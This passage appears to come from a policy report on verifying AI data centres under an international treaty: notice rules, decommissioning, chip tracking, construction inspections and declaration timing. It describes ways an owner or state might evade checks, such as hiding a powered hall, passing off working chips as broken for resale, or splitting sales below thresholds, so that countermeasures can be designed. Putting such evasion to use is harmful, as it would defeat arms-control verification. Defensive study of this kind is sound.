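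The American method would suit AI sites better than the British one. Under the final UK rule, an operator can enlarge a plant without changing its type and report the work afterwards. Other states most need advance notice of increases in an AI site's capacity, but the site's type may never change. A list written for each site could name the additions and links that require notice. The notice period would have to be much shorter than 180 days, as it would for a new site.

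### Notice for hardware, reports for software

A similar division for AI would depend on whether a change requires new equipment. Chips, fibre and switches take time to order and install, so an owner can give notice without delaying the work much. Operators may change a software setting several times a day in response to faults or demand, and a notice period for each change would stop them from running the site efficiently.

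| Change | What the owner reports | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that raise the total by more than the minimum | New total, hall and chip type | Before delivery |
| A new link between halls or sites, or more bandwidth on an old one | Route, bandwidth and equipment | Before installation |
| A new layout using installed equipment, within the declared range | Log of layouts used | Every 90 days |
| A layout outside the declared range | Revised declaration | Before the change |
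| Joint training with another site over a slow link | Sites involved and computing work planned | Before the job starts |

The 90 days match the draft treaty's interval for updating its register. The last row is necessary because training over an ordinary internet connection may involve no new hardware. That row would work best as part of the treaty's rules on training, since inspectors would have to examine the training job.

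### The risk of too many reports

Even with this division, companies could object that reporting would overwhelm them and the inspectorate. Suppose operators rearranged the network ten times a day at each of the 96 sites in Epoch's database. If every change needed a report, inspectors would receive about 350,000 a year, and a dangerous change could easily go unnoticed among them.

A rule that required declarations to describe the links in use would be unworkable, because failures alone would make the declarations out of date within minutes. The Decoupled DiLoCo simulations assume that each chip is interrupted once a year. At that rate, a cluster of 120,000 chips would have an interruption about every four and a half minutes, and software would often respond by changing which chips worked together.

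Britain's nuclear operators raised similar concerns about far fewer changes. Of the 12 respondents who commented on the new design rules, five accepted the 15-day deadline, while others said they needed longer for internal approval or that some changes happened too quickly to prepare for. The government kept the duty but extended the deadline, and it gave operators three years to move to the IAEA's forms. A speaker in the Lords debate put the cost to business of all the amendments at £200,000 to £300,000, which is small for the industry.

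Owners could avoid most routine reports by declaring a range of permitted layouts. The owner of a site with two halls might declare that the chips could work as one group of 120,000, as two groups of 60,000 or in any smaller groups, with no fast link to another site. Operators could then switch between these layouts without reporting each change, as long as they kept a log. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats adaptable factories similarly, requiring a declaration for each regulated activity that takes place there.

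Inspectors should treat the site as a cluster of 120,000, whatever its layout on the day they visit. They would check that the installed equipment could not support anything larger and compare samples of the log with the switches' records. If they found a fibre to a third hall, the owner could not defend it as a routine change.

Owners would be tempted to declare the widest possible range to avoid ever filing again. The treaty could discourage this by basing the number of inspections on the largest permitted layout and by excluding equipment the owner had not yet installed. A company that wanted to be free to join all its halls would have to accept inspections suited to the combined cluster, even in years when it kept the halls separate.

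## When can a dismantled cluster leave the register?

An owner who closes a hall for good will want to stop filing declarations and admitting inspectors. A treaty should release the site from these duties only when inspectors know where all its chips went and refilling the hall would take about as long as converting an ordinary building. The chips need a separate rule because they can be moved and running again elsewhere within weeks.

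### Four ways to close a cluster

An owner could call a cluster closed after switching it off, disconnecting it, removing the chips, or stripping the building so that it could not house a cluster again. The times in the table are rough estimates, based partly on how fast xAI and Oracle filled their halls.

| Condition | Evidence | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Meter readings, a cold roof in infrared images, cameras or inspectors in the hall | Hours to days |
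| Disconnected | Missing cables and switches, seals on network ports | Days if the equipment is still on site, otherwise weeks or longer |
| Emptied of chips | Serial numbers checked at the old site and the new one | Three weeks to three months, if power and cooling still work and the owner has chips |
| Unable to house a cluster | Missing transformers and cooling plant, a cancelled electricity contract | Four months to several years |

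The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats switching a cluster off as a safeguard, not as grounds for removing it from the register. If inspectors cannot verify what a cluster is doing, the owner must power it down, and inspectors or approved devices must keep checking that it stays off. This is sensible, since a cluster that is switched off but still has its chips could be training a model again the next day.

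Disconnected chips are less of a worry because training large models over slow links is still difficult, despite Google's experiments. If a treaty counts every chip on a site, linked or not, disconnecting them does not affect the register.

Removing the chips ends the cluster, but the site can be used for another. The first Colossus cluster grew by 75,000 chips in about three weeks. An owner with working power and cooling and a supply of chips could refill an empty hall at a similar pace.

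More efficient chips can also make a hall suitable again after inspectors have judged it too small. An emptied hall with 60 MW of power for computing could run Blackwell chips equivalent to about 74,000 H100s, which is below a threshold of 101,000. With the chips expected at Hyperion, the same hall could run the equivalent of 150,000 H100s. Inspectors should therefore reassess released sites whenever a much more efficient chip comes on sale.

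### Closed-down and decommissioned nuclear plants

The IAEA's safeguards glossary has separate terms for three stages of closing a nuclear plant.

| IAEA status | What it means | Closest match for an AI site |
|---|---|---|
| Shut-down | The plant is not operating but still contains nuclear material, and it could restart in a short time | Switched off, with chips in place |
| Closed-down | Operations have stopped permanently and the nuclear material is gone | Emptied of chips |
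| Decommissioned for safeguards purposes | Essential equipment is also gone or inoperable, so nobody can use the plant for nuclear material | Unable to house a cluster |

A state cannot give a nuclear plant the last status by itself. The state's safeguards duties continue until the IAEA has verified that the plant qualifies, according to *Considerations for Safeguards Implementation in the Post-Operational Facility Life Cycle*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and two other US organisations. Hundreds of plants worldwide are at some stage of this process.

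Wagman's *Applying Nuclear Safeguards During Decommissioning* describes the usual order of work at a reactor. The operator first sends the spent fuel to storage or disposal, and inspectors install extra monitoring equipment to track it to a known location. The operator then dismantles the essential equipment, leaving the reactor core until last. The IAEA stops its routine inspections only after the state has submitted updated design information and inspectors have confirmed that no nuclear material remains and that the essential equipment is gone or disabled. *Knowledge Transfer and Training in Safeguards for Decommissioned Nuclear Facilities* notes that the inspectors' work decreases during this process because they have less material and equipment to check. An AI treaty could likewise require fewer visits to an empty hall while keeping it on the register.

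Inspectors normally have to see the essential equipment for themselves, but radiation keeps them away from much of it at Fukushima Dai-ichi, the Japanese nuclear plant wrecked in 2011. *Determination of ‘Decommissioned for Safeguards Purposes’ of the Post-Accident Facilities* (Murray, Horton and colleagues, 2023) explains that IAEA staff therefore looked for a way to reach a finding from the condition of the reactor's systems as a whole. This approach would only partly work for a data centre damaged by fire or bombing. Inspectors could conclude from the ruined power and cooling equipment that the hall could not operate, but the owner might have removed the chips beforehand.

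### The essential equipment of a data centre

A nuclear plant's essential equipment list contains whatever the plant needs to operate. By that standard, a data centre's list would include chips, network switches, transformers and cooling, since a cluster needs all of them to run.

The draft treaty's definition of AI hardware is almost as broad, and includes networking, power and cooling equipment as well as chips. However, its definition of a covered cluster counts only chips, so a hall stops being a covered cluster when 16 or fewer H100-equivalents remain, even if the other equipment is ready for more chips. The draft ends monitoring of a chip factory once inspectors have overseen its closure or conversion, but its article on clusters has no such procedure for data centres.

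If the list of equipment to be removed covered only chips, a hall could leave the register and be refilled within weeks. Adding transformers to the list would make refilling much slower, because a new grid connection can take years. But transformers also serve factories and ordinary data centres. The electricity supply may be the most valuable thing a closed AI site can offer its next tenant, so an owner who had to remove it would probably keep the site on the register instead.

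A better list would focus on the equipment that distinguishes an AI hall from other buildings with a large power supply. At Abilene's density, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips needs about 150 kilowatts. Ordinary server racks usually need a small fraction of that, so they don't need heavy power lines to each rack or pipes for liquid coolant. Inspectors could require the owner to remove the lines, the pipes and the fast switches, but let the substation stay. The hall might still hold older chips, such as air-cooled H100s, in less crowded racks, which is one reason inspectors would also have to keep track of the chips.

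### Converted chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a test for when a building has lost its dangerous features. States must normally destroy their chemical weapons plants, including the equipment and buildings. In "exceptional cases of compelling need" a state may ask to convert a plant to peaceful use, and the member states decide together whether to allow it. Under Article V, paragraph 14, a converted plant must be no more capable of being turned back into a weapons plant than any ordinary plant that does not work with Schedule 1 chemicals.

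Part V of the OPCW's Verification Annex requires the state to destroy all the specialised equipment and remove any special features of the buildings. The state must also explain how it will prevent the plant from serving as a standby weapons factory. Afterwards nobody may use the plant for Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals.

Inspectors keep "unimpeded access" for ten years after the OPCW's Director-General certifies the conversion (paragraph 85). They may look at every area and piece of equipment and take samples, and the state must report on the plant each year. After the ten years, the Executive Council decides what form continued checks should take. If a state instead destroys a plant completely, the OPCW ends its routine verification as soon as inspectors confirm that everything on the inventory has been destroyed.

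Closing a plant is not enough for either outcome. A closed weapons plant has its equipment disconnected, its pipes blocked and its access routes for heavy transport cut, yet inspectors may still visit up to four times a year. The state may maintain the plant only for safety and may not replace process equipment, which prevents it from modernising the plant. An AI treaty could adopt the same restriction, so that an owner could not install better cooling in a hall listed as empty.

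To apply the conversion test to AI sites, a treaty would have to define what counts as ordinary. An ordinary data centre already has power and cooling, and a state might fit several thousand AI chips into one without attracting notice. A former AI hall could therefore pass the test while remaining quite easy to refill. A comparison with an ordinary factory would be stricter. xAI turned a factory into a working cluster in 122 days, so a treaty could require inspectors to judge that refilling a hall would take at least four months before it is released. Similarly, the Convention requires that a plant temporarily converted to destroy chemical weapons take at least as long to reactivate as a closed one.

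Ten years of unrestricted access would be harder to justify for a data centre than for a former nerve-agent plant, because the next tenant might be a bank or a hospital with confidential records, and satellite images and electricity data could reveal a new cluster more cheaply than visits could. The treaty could instead allow access for as long as the site has enough power to exceed the threshold with the best chips on sale. An owner who wanted to end access sooner could give up part of the electricity contract.

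### How long AI chips stay useful

Used AI chips have many potential buyers, whereas a used reactor core goes to a waste treatment facility. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that requests to one new marketplace ranged from hundreds of chips to tens of thousands. A few purchases at the upper end of that range could supply a cluster of more than 101,000 H100-equivalents.

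Nobody has published an authoritative figure for how long these chips last in service, according to IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*. Scher and colleagues put the life cycle at "only a few years". Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* says a chip may be competitive for training the most advanced models for only one or two years, while companies spread its cost over five or six. The industry justifies the longer period by saying that old training chips move on to running finished models and later to general scientific computing, an argument the Princeton analysis finds sound in principle.

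Company accounts do not settle how long AI chips stay useful. In the same quarter of 2025, Amazon shortened the period over which it writes off its servers and Meta lengthened its own, according to the industry blog Hashrate Index. The blog argues that AI chips keep economic value for five to seven years or more. Physical failure does not seem to limit their useful life. If staff replace 0.45% of chips a year, the rate at the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, about 98% of the original chips would still be in place after five years. That rate comes from a single centre, though, and failures may become more common as chips age.

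Prices also suggest that older chips remain useful. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a recovery in H100 rents, which analysts had expected to fall steeply as Blackwell chips arrived. It also reports that customers have booked all the new capacity due to open until August or September 2026. Barkr, which has its own index of used-chip prices, found that the same models cost about 18% more in March 2026 than in July 2024. But its data include public listings, and IntuitionLabs warns that asking prices are not completed sales. The shortage could also end, which would push many old chips out of use at once.

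Export controls raise the value of old chips further in China. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price on the black market there, to as much as $82,000. Servers with newer B300 chips sell for up to $3.4 million, five or six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). Dealers in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had run out and that buyers were settling for H200s, H100s and even A100s, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). Someone who dismantles a cluster could therefore make a large profit by secretly selling some of its chips.

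### Broken and surplus chips in the draft treaty

Article V, paragraph 7, of the draft treaty responds to this risk by counting broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned chips as working ones until the inspectorate has arranged certification of their destruction. Nobody may destroy chips without oversight, or salvage or resell parts from them without express permission.

The rule applies even to dead chips because inspectors have few ways to confirm that a chip is dead. A broken chip may be unable to prove its identity with a cryptographic key, as a working chip can when it has power. An owner could therefore report a working chip as broken, hand over a dummy with a copied serial number and sell the real chip. Inspectors could compare reported failures with the normal rate. A cluster of 100,000 chips should have about 450 replacements a year at the American centre's rate, so an owner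 who reported 5,000 would have to explain the difference.

The rule would add little to an honest owner's total. If the owner of that cluster kept every broken chip for five years, the register would list about 102,250 chips instead of 100,000. The ban on salvage would probably cause more trouble, because a server with one failed chip may contain seven good ones, along with memory and other parts that a repair shop could use. Inspectors could permit repairs at approved workshops that account for every chip they receive.

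### Following chips to a new owner

Owners would have a strong objection to a rule that made destruction the only way to close a site, because used equipment can be resold. They would lose equipment with years of use left, and start-ups and universities would lose a source of cheaper chips. Some owners would keep old halls open instead, leaving inspectors with more sites to visit.

The draft treaty avoids most of this problem because an owner can sell working chips instead of destroying them. The inspectorate tracks sales within and between member states and normally approves them, but it normally refuses sales to buyers outside the treaty. The rules on advance notice of transfers also apply, so inspectors can watch the chips leave. The IAEA similarly follows spent fuel to a known location before it releases a reactor.

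A treaty could make the seller responsible for each chip until inspectors find it at the buyer's site. Suppose a seller closes a hall of 120,000 H100s, sells 118,000 to a declared data centre and sends 2,000 for destruction. If inspectors count 117,200 at the new site and certify all 2,000 destroyed, the seller would still have to account for 800. The old site would stay on the register until then, even though the hall is empty.

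Sales in small lots are harder to control. The chips from the same hall could go to 7,500 buyers, 16 to each, and no purchase alone would create a covered cluster. The draft forbids states from splitting up clusters to avoid the first round of declarations, and it requires "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, but a genuine sale to thousands of small firms would not clearly break either rule. Under a treaty with a threshold of 101,000, two buyers could take 60,000 chips each, and neither would have to declare a site.

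The threshold for tracking chips should therefore be much lower than the threshold for declaring sites. If sellers had to report every buyer of more than 16 H100-equivalents, selling the 120,000 chips in lots of 1,000 would require 120 reports, a manageable number. The buyers would not have to declare their halls, but inspectors would know where to look if the chips began to collect in one place again.

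## How could inspectors check a building site against its declaration?

If a state declares a site when its owner signs an electricity contract, inspectors can visit long before any chips are installed. They could compare the building with its drawings at each stage of construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. No international inspectorate is known to have done this at a data centre. Outside analysts have studied many AI sites using satellite images, which show roughly how large a site is but not whether it has a hidden room.

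### The search for hidden rooms

Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing design information verification from the IAEA. Inspectors would visit during construction to check that the builders had left no hidden room for an undeclared cluster. Baker and colleagues list this among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible to circumvent. They put more trust in security features on chips, monitoring devices and disclosures by staff.

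That rating is fair, since a floor plan doesn't show what software the chips will run. But a hall of AI chips is harder to conceal than a pipe in a nuclear plant. Suppose an owner hides 100 racks of Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 18,000 H100s. With aisles, they might need 300 square metres, which is easy to hide in a very large building. But at Abilene's density they would draw about 15 MW and need enough cooling to remove that heat. Inspectors should therefore trace the power cables and coolant pipes as carefully as they measure the walls.

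### From foundations to cables

The best time to check the ground floor is just before builders pour the concrete, because a duct that had been capped and buried would be very hard to find afterwards. In a guide for governments, the IAEA (2014) describes inspectors photographing the forms, the moulds that hold wet concrete in place. At a data centre, inspectors would compare the forms and open trenches with the drawings of basements, pipes and cable ducts, and ask about any duct that led off the declared site. Local building inspectors often visit at the same point to check that a structure will be safe, so contractors already know how to plan for such visits.

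Once the frame is up, inspectors could measure every room and add up the results. If a hall is 200 metres long on the outside but its rooms and walls add up to only 188, the owner would have to explain the other 12. IAEA inspectors walk through nuclear plants with detailed plans and look for features the plans omit. A laser scan like those at Rokkasho, made before workers close the walls and ceilings, would show what lies behind them. After that, inspectors could still find a gap by measuring, but they might have to open a wall to see what was in it.

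To check power and cooling, inspectors would note the ratings of the transformers, generators, chillers and pumps, then trace each large cable and pipe to the room it serves. They would ask for an explanation of any branch that ended at a blank wall. Ceilings and floor panels soon cover much of this equipment, but inspectors can usually still reach it because maintenance crews need access.

Checking chip installation requires the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if governments let them in. Inspectors would compare the number, model and position of the racks with the floor plan. The easiest time to do this is between delivery and the first customer's job, because opening a rack later could interrupt a job.

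To check the network, inspectors would count the ports on each switch and see where every bundle of fibre leaves the hall. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper that proposes monitoring devices for existing AI hardware, relies on similar visits to confirm that technicians have installed and wired the devices correctly. Closed walls are less of an obstacle at this stage because many cables run in open trays. Inspectors need to see the foundations only once, but they would have to repeat the network check for as long as the cluster was running, because a technician can move a plug soon after they leave.

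### Building sites that move too fast

Inspectors have to arrive at the right moment. The IAEA advises plant operators to mark "hold points" in the construction schedule, when the national authority and the IAEA review progress together. This suits reactors, which take years to build. Stopping work for a week at each of five stages would have added 35 days to xAI's first Colossus project, which took 122 days. Owners of fast projects would probably accept hold points only if inspectors lived near the site and could finish each check in about a day.

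Colossus also had no foundation stage to inspect, because xAI moved into an existing factory. In such a building, inspectors would have to rely on old drawings, new measurements and scans. A similar problem arises when a supplier delivers part of a data centre as a finished module with its pipes and cables already enclosed. The IAEA sometimes visits manufacturers to see equipment before it becomes inaccessible, and inspectors could visit a module factory for the same reason.

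Expansion adds another difficulty because builders may be working beside a hall that is already running. The IAEA guide describes a spent nuclear fuel store whose operator added new ponds while the old ones were in use. The operator put up a temporary wall so that inspectors could keep the old ponds under surveillance. A crane next to the wall then blocked a camera's view, so the inspectors had to measure the store and compare it with the design to check that nobody had opened a new route for the fuel. At an AI site, a new phase can follow every few months, so inspectors might have to deal with temporary walls and blocked cameras almost continuously.

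### A ceiling on computing capacity

Before any chips arrive, the power and cooling equipment limits how much computing the hall can do at once. The lower of the two limits is the one that counts:

power for computing ≤ the smaller of (electricity supply ÷ 1.2) and (cooling capacity ÷ 1.05)

The 1.2 is Epoch AI's usual ratio, for the largest cloud companies, of a site's total power to the power its computing equipment draws at peak. The 1.05 is an assumed allowance for heat from lights and power supplies.

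Suppose inspectors find transformers that can deliver 180 MW and chillers that can remove 126 MW of heat. The transformers could support 150 MW of computing, but the chillers would limit it to 120 MW. With Blackwell chips at Abilene's density, 120 MW would run about 148,000 H100-equivalents. If the state had declared 100,000, the hall could run nearly 50% more than declared, and inspectors should ask what the extra equipment was for.

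Surplus cooling equipment is a reason to ask questions, but it can't prove that a declaration is false. Owners install spare chillers so that a breakdown doesn't stop the cluster. If one chiller in six is a spare, the usable cooling supports 100 MW of computing, or 123,000 H100-equivalents. An owner may also have bought equipment for a later phase.

The ceiling also rises as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the site's capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW two years later, using Epoch's 8-bit measure. Power would grow by two-thirds, while capacity would reach about four and a half times its earlier level. Even a tight power limit would therefore soon allow much more computing capacity than it did when inspectors approved the building.

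The ceiling also does not limit installed capacity, which includes chips that are switched off. An owner can bring in portable turbines, as SpaceX did at Colossus 2, so inspectors would have to check the equipment again whenever it changed.

### What satellite images have shown

Epoch AI distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse by looking for a combination of large cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Its staff count the cooling units and their fans, and measure either the fans or the space the units take up. From these figures, a statistical model based on specifications for hundreds of cooling products estimates how much heat the units remove.

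Estimating a building's capacity from its cooling towers can be very accurate. At one building on Google's Omaha site, analysts counted seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which implies about 212 MW.

Other results are rougher. Where Epoch had a reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, its model gave 77 to 118% of that value. Epoch had already adjusted the model to fit those references, so errors at new sites may be larger. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half the estimate to double it. Even at Abilene, one of the best-documented sites, six methods gave estimates of 139 to 190 MW for the total power of each building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. The 15 MW for 100 hidden racks would be too small to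 detect within that range.

The worst errors in estimating a site's power from its cooling equipment come from mistaking one kind of cooling for another. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which it recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. An inspector on site could have identified the equipment from its label.

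Images are more reliable for following construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images of a 100 MW project in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its developer, Khazna. The company said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows disturbed earth. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel appears nearly complete only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", so a treaty would need to define each stage states must report.

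The same study suggests that images of an unfinished floor could show where rows of racks will stand, which would help to estimate capacity, but it does not demonstrate this at a real site. If the method works, satellites could record the floor layout before the roof hides it, though only if one passes on a clear day at the right stage of construction.

It is harder to tell from above whether a finished hall is running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* labelled two buildings at Abilene as "likely fully operational" in an image from 26 September 2025, but Epoch's later timeline shows only one running that month and the second starting in December. Heat is better evidence. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW unit with a reported start date of October 2025. Its rooftop cooling was installed but uniformly cold, so SynMax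 concluded that the unit was not yet running. This reasoning is sound because a working hall of that size must give off a lot of heat.

### Permits, meters, suppliers and staff

Permits let outsiders compare what an owner promised with what it built. At xAI's first Colossus site, campaigners photographed 35 gas turbines from an aeroplane in April 2025, although the Federation of American Scientists gives the permitted number as 15. After complaints, xAI began removing turbines. It received a permit for 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12. This effort, which private citizens started, is probably the closest anyone has come to checking an AI site against a declaration.

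Public construction records are uneven because state and local law determines which documents are open, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Air permits usually list a site's backup generators, whose combined capacity often matches its peak load. But Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that. A treaty could require countries to hand over the same documents wherever a site is built, including documents they don't publish.

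Electricity meters would be more useful at a declared site than in a search for secret sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a steady load of 10 MW could come from a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter or a paper mill. At a declared AI site, inspectors already know what the building is for and only need to measure its power use. If the declared equipment can draw at most 120 MW and the meter shows 135 MW for a week, something is missing from the declaration. Where the owner generates its own power, inspectors would need a meter on the generators or records of the gas supply.

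Inspectors can ask suppliers what they delivered to the site. If the drawings show 20 chillers and the manufacturer delivered 26, inspectors can ask to see the other six. They could make the same comparison for switches, transformers and coolant pumps, which an owner buys from different companies. An owner who wanted to hide a room would need all those suppliers to keep quiet or falsify their records.

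The people who build a site may be the best source of information about it, because electricians and pipefitters know where the cables and pipes go. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of their employer's claims in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a government can't easily stop them from reporting a lie. Inspectors could also interview workers separately and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues admit that nobody knows how reliable this would be, because a state could use a small, loyal crew under close surveillance. But a small crew would take longer to fit out a large hidden hall, which would give inspectors more time to find it in other ways.

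### Visits that protect secrets

Owners have good reasons to limit these visits. A floor plan can show a rival how a company cools and connects its chips, or show a thief or saboteur where the alarms and main cables are. A label on a cage may identify a customer. Early visits are less risky because an empty building contains no models or customer data, but the drawings stay sensitive for the life of the site.

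Under managed access, the owner and inspectors agree on limits that still let the inspectors do their work. The IAEA's additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, allows such limits for several purposes, including protecting commercial secrets. An operator may, for example, choose a route that avoids proprietary equipment. At a data centre, staff could cover screens and customers' names, and lead inspectors past the alarm controls without stopping.

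An owner could abuse this by calling a hidden hall a security room. Inspectors could test the claim without entering, by measuring the room from outside and checking the cables and pipes that serve it. A room of alarm equipment would not need 15 MW of power or a supply of coolant. If the owner refused these checks, inspectors should record the room as unverified.

Inspections need separate rules for photographs. At one nuclear location, security staff accompanied IAEA inspectors, helped them keep sensitive objects out of their pictures, and then reviewed the pictures with them. The state and the operator may also keep copies, so that they know exactly what the IAEA has. The same procedure would work in a half-built data hall, where most pictures would show concrete, pipes and empty trays.

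The most sensitive drawings could stay in the building. The IAEA leaves some design documents, diagrams and photographs at nuclear plants under seal or camera surveillance, and inspectors re-examine them on later visits. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar rule for computing records, under which confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form.

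If a government bars inspectors from the site, they also lose access to the sealed drawings, because the government keeps them. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the drawing file, would help a little. Inspectors could keep it at headquarters without learning anything about the layout, and later use it to check whether anyone had altered the file. They would still need the file itself to plan a visit.

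### Tested methods and paper proposals

Most of the methods that analysts have tried at data centres work from outside the fence.

| Method | Experience at data centres |
|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Regular use by Epoch AI, SynMax and others |
| Infrared surveys by drone | Trials at several sites |
| Comparing permits with visible equipment | Several cases, all based on public records |
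| Security cameras | Standard, but under the owner's control |
| International inspectors comparing construction with drawings | None known |
| International inspectors counting chips | None known, though it needs no new technology |
| Managed access, jointly reviewed photographs and sealed drawings under a treaty | None known; the precedents are nuclear |
| Devices that monitor chips and networks for a treaty | Mostly unbuilt or untested |

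Researchers have begun to examine which nuclear verification methods would work for AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools on paper, without trials at data centres. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Some agreements could rely on existing hardware, but others would need heavy investment in new equipment.

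Any inspectorate would also need enough staff. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University, expects a future AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection systems. It estimates that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. Monthly visits to the 96 sites in Epoch's database would total 1,152 a year, more than a third of that number, not counting extra visits for hold points. A pilot at one or two sites whose owners volunteered would show how long each check takes, and would cost little compared with the sites themselves.

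### Sites that nobody declared

Even a perfect inspection proves only that one site matches its declaration. The state may have another cluster elsewhere, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that inspectors who cannot find hidden sites see only the computing the state chooses to show them. They cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images that found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. They also estimate that about a million AI chips may be unaccounted for worldwide, and that a state actively hiding a site might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

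Inspectors would need the right to visit unregistered sites. If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, part of a draft treaty, would allow challenge inspections of suspected sites "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". Scher and colleagues consider sending inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre. Inspectors could find some leads at declared sites, since an electrician or chiller supplier who helped build a declared hall may also have worked on a hidden one.

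## How much warning would each rule give?

If a treaty requires owners to declare a site based on its planned capacity, other states can learn of a large site more than a year before it passes the threshold. If the treaty requires a declaration only once enough chips are in service, they get no warning. The 180-day period used for nuclear plants is too short for slow AI projects and too long for the fastest ones. A treaty should instead require several short filings tied to steps in construction, and bar owners from running a new hall until inspectors have had a fixed time to check it.

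### One site under every rule

Suppose the threshold is 100,000 H100-equivalents. On 1 January of year 1, a company approves a site for 160,000, to be built in four equal phases, and signs a contract for all the electricity. Builders start on 1 March. Engineers commission the phases 8, 11, 14 and 17 months after approval, and the chips for each phase arrive a month earlier. The third phase takes the capacity in service to 120,000 on 1 March of year 2.

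| Rule | Declaration due | Warning before the first phase runs | Warning before 100,000 are in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 1 January, year 1 | 8 months | 14 months |
| Start of construction* | 1 March, year 1 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 180 days before first operation* | 5 March, year 1 | 6 months | 12 months |
| First chips arrive* | 1 August, year 1 | 1 month | 7 months |
| First commissioning* | 1 September, year 1 | None | 6 months |
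| 180 days before the site passes the threshold | 2 September, year 1 | None | 6 months |
| Yearly forecast, due 60 days before the year begins | 2 November, year 1 | None | 4 months |
| Installed capacity | 1 February, year 2 | None | 1 month |
| Commissioned capacity | 1 March, year 2 | None | None |
| Yearly report on past activity, due 90 days after the year ends | 31 March, year 3 | None | None (13 months late) |
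| Measured peak, at 40% utilisation | Never | None | None |

*At a site whose planned capacity exceeds the threshold.

The two 180-day rules set deadlines six months apart because they count back from different events. Counting back from the day the site passes the threshold makes the notice due one day after the first phase opens. If a treaty gave only the number of days, owners could choose the later date.

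The measured-peak rule would give no warning. At 40% utilisation, the finished site would deliver the equivalent of 64,000 H100s at full speed, so the owner would never have to declare it.

If the treaty also limits training, the warning inspectors get before the first phase starts running is the more important of the two. At 40% utilisation, 40,000 H100-equivalents would take less than 18 hours to perform 10^24 operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for a training run. Every rule that gives inspectors time before that point relies on planned capacity.

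An owner could weaken those rules by approving the site in two halves. If the company approved 80,000 on 1 January and the other 80,000 on 1 November, the planned-capacity rule would give only four months' warning, unless the treaty counted everything covered by the electricity contract.

### A cluster built in 122 days

The first Colossus cluster took 122 days from the start of work to operation. A 180-day notice for a project that fast would be due 58 days before work began.

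Keeping the 180 days would make an owner who was ready to start wait 58 days, adding almost half to the length of the project. Little equipment would sit idle during the wait, because the owner would not yet have taken delivery of the chips. But companies in countries outside the treaty would not have to wait, and companies in member countries would complain to their governments about that.

Shortening the notice period for everyone would lose warning time that slower projects can easily give. A 90-day notice would be due on day 32 of a 122-day project, which may be acceptable. At Abilene, where the first building took about 16 months, it would not be due until more than four-fifths of the way through construction.

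A treaty could instead bar the owner from running the cluster until inspectors have checked it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention bars a new Schedule 1 facility from operating without an inspection agreement. Even an owner who built quickly would have to wait for the inspection. This would protect inspectors' access, but it could not replace early notice because it would not give other governments more time to respond.

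It would also make obstruction possible. In the draft treaty, the inspectorate must approve every transfer of chips, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so either could keep a rival's finished hall idle. At Abilene's density, a phase of 40,000 H100-equivalents needs about 33 MW, and Epoch AI's cost figures imply about $850 million for its servers and network. Spread over five years, that is about $3.25 million for each week the equipment is unused.

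Inspectors should therefore have a deadline, perhaps 14 days after the owner reports that a hall is ready. If they miss it, the hall could open with inspectors and monitoring equipment inside. The OPCW text of the Convention has a similar fallback for converting weapons plants to peaceful use. If the state and the Executive Council cannot agree on a verification plan, the conversion goes ahead under continuous monitoring, with inspectors present.

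### How navies announced new ships

Another weakness of counting back from an opening date is that nobody knows the date for certain. If the third phase of the invented site opened a month early, a notice filed exactly 180 days before the planned date would be 30 days late. Naval treaties between the world wars avoided this problem by tying reports to events that had already happened, and later by counting forward from the notice.

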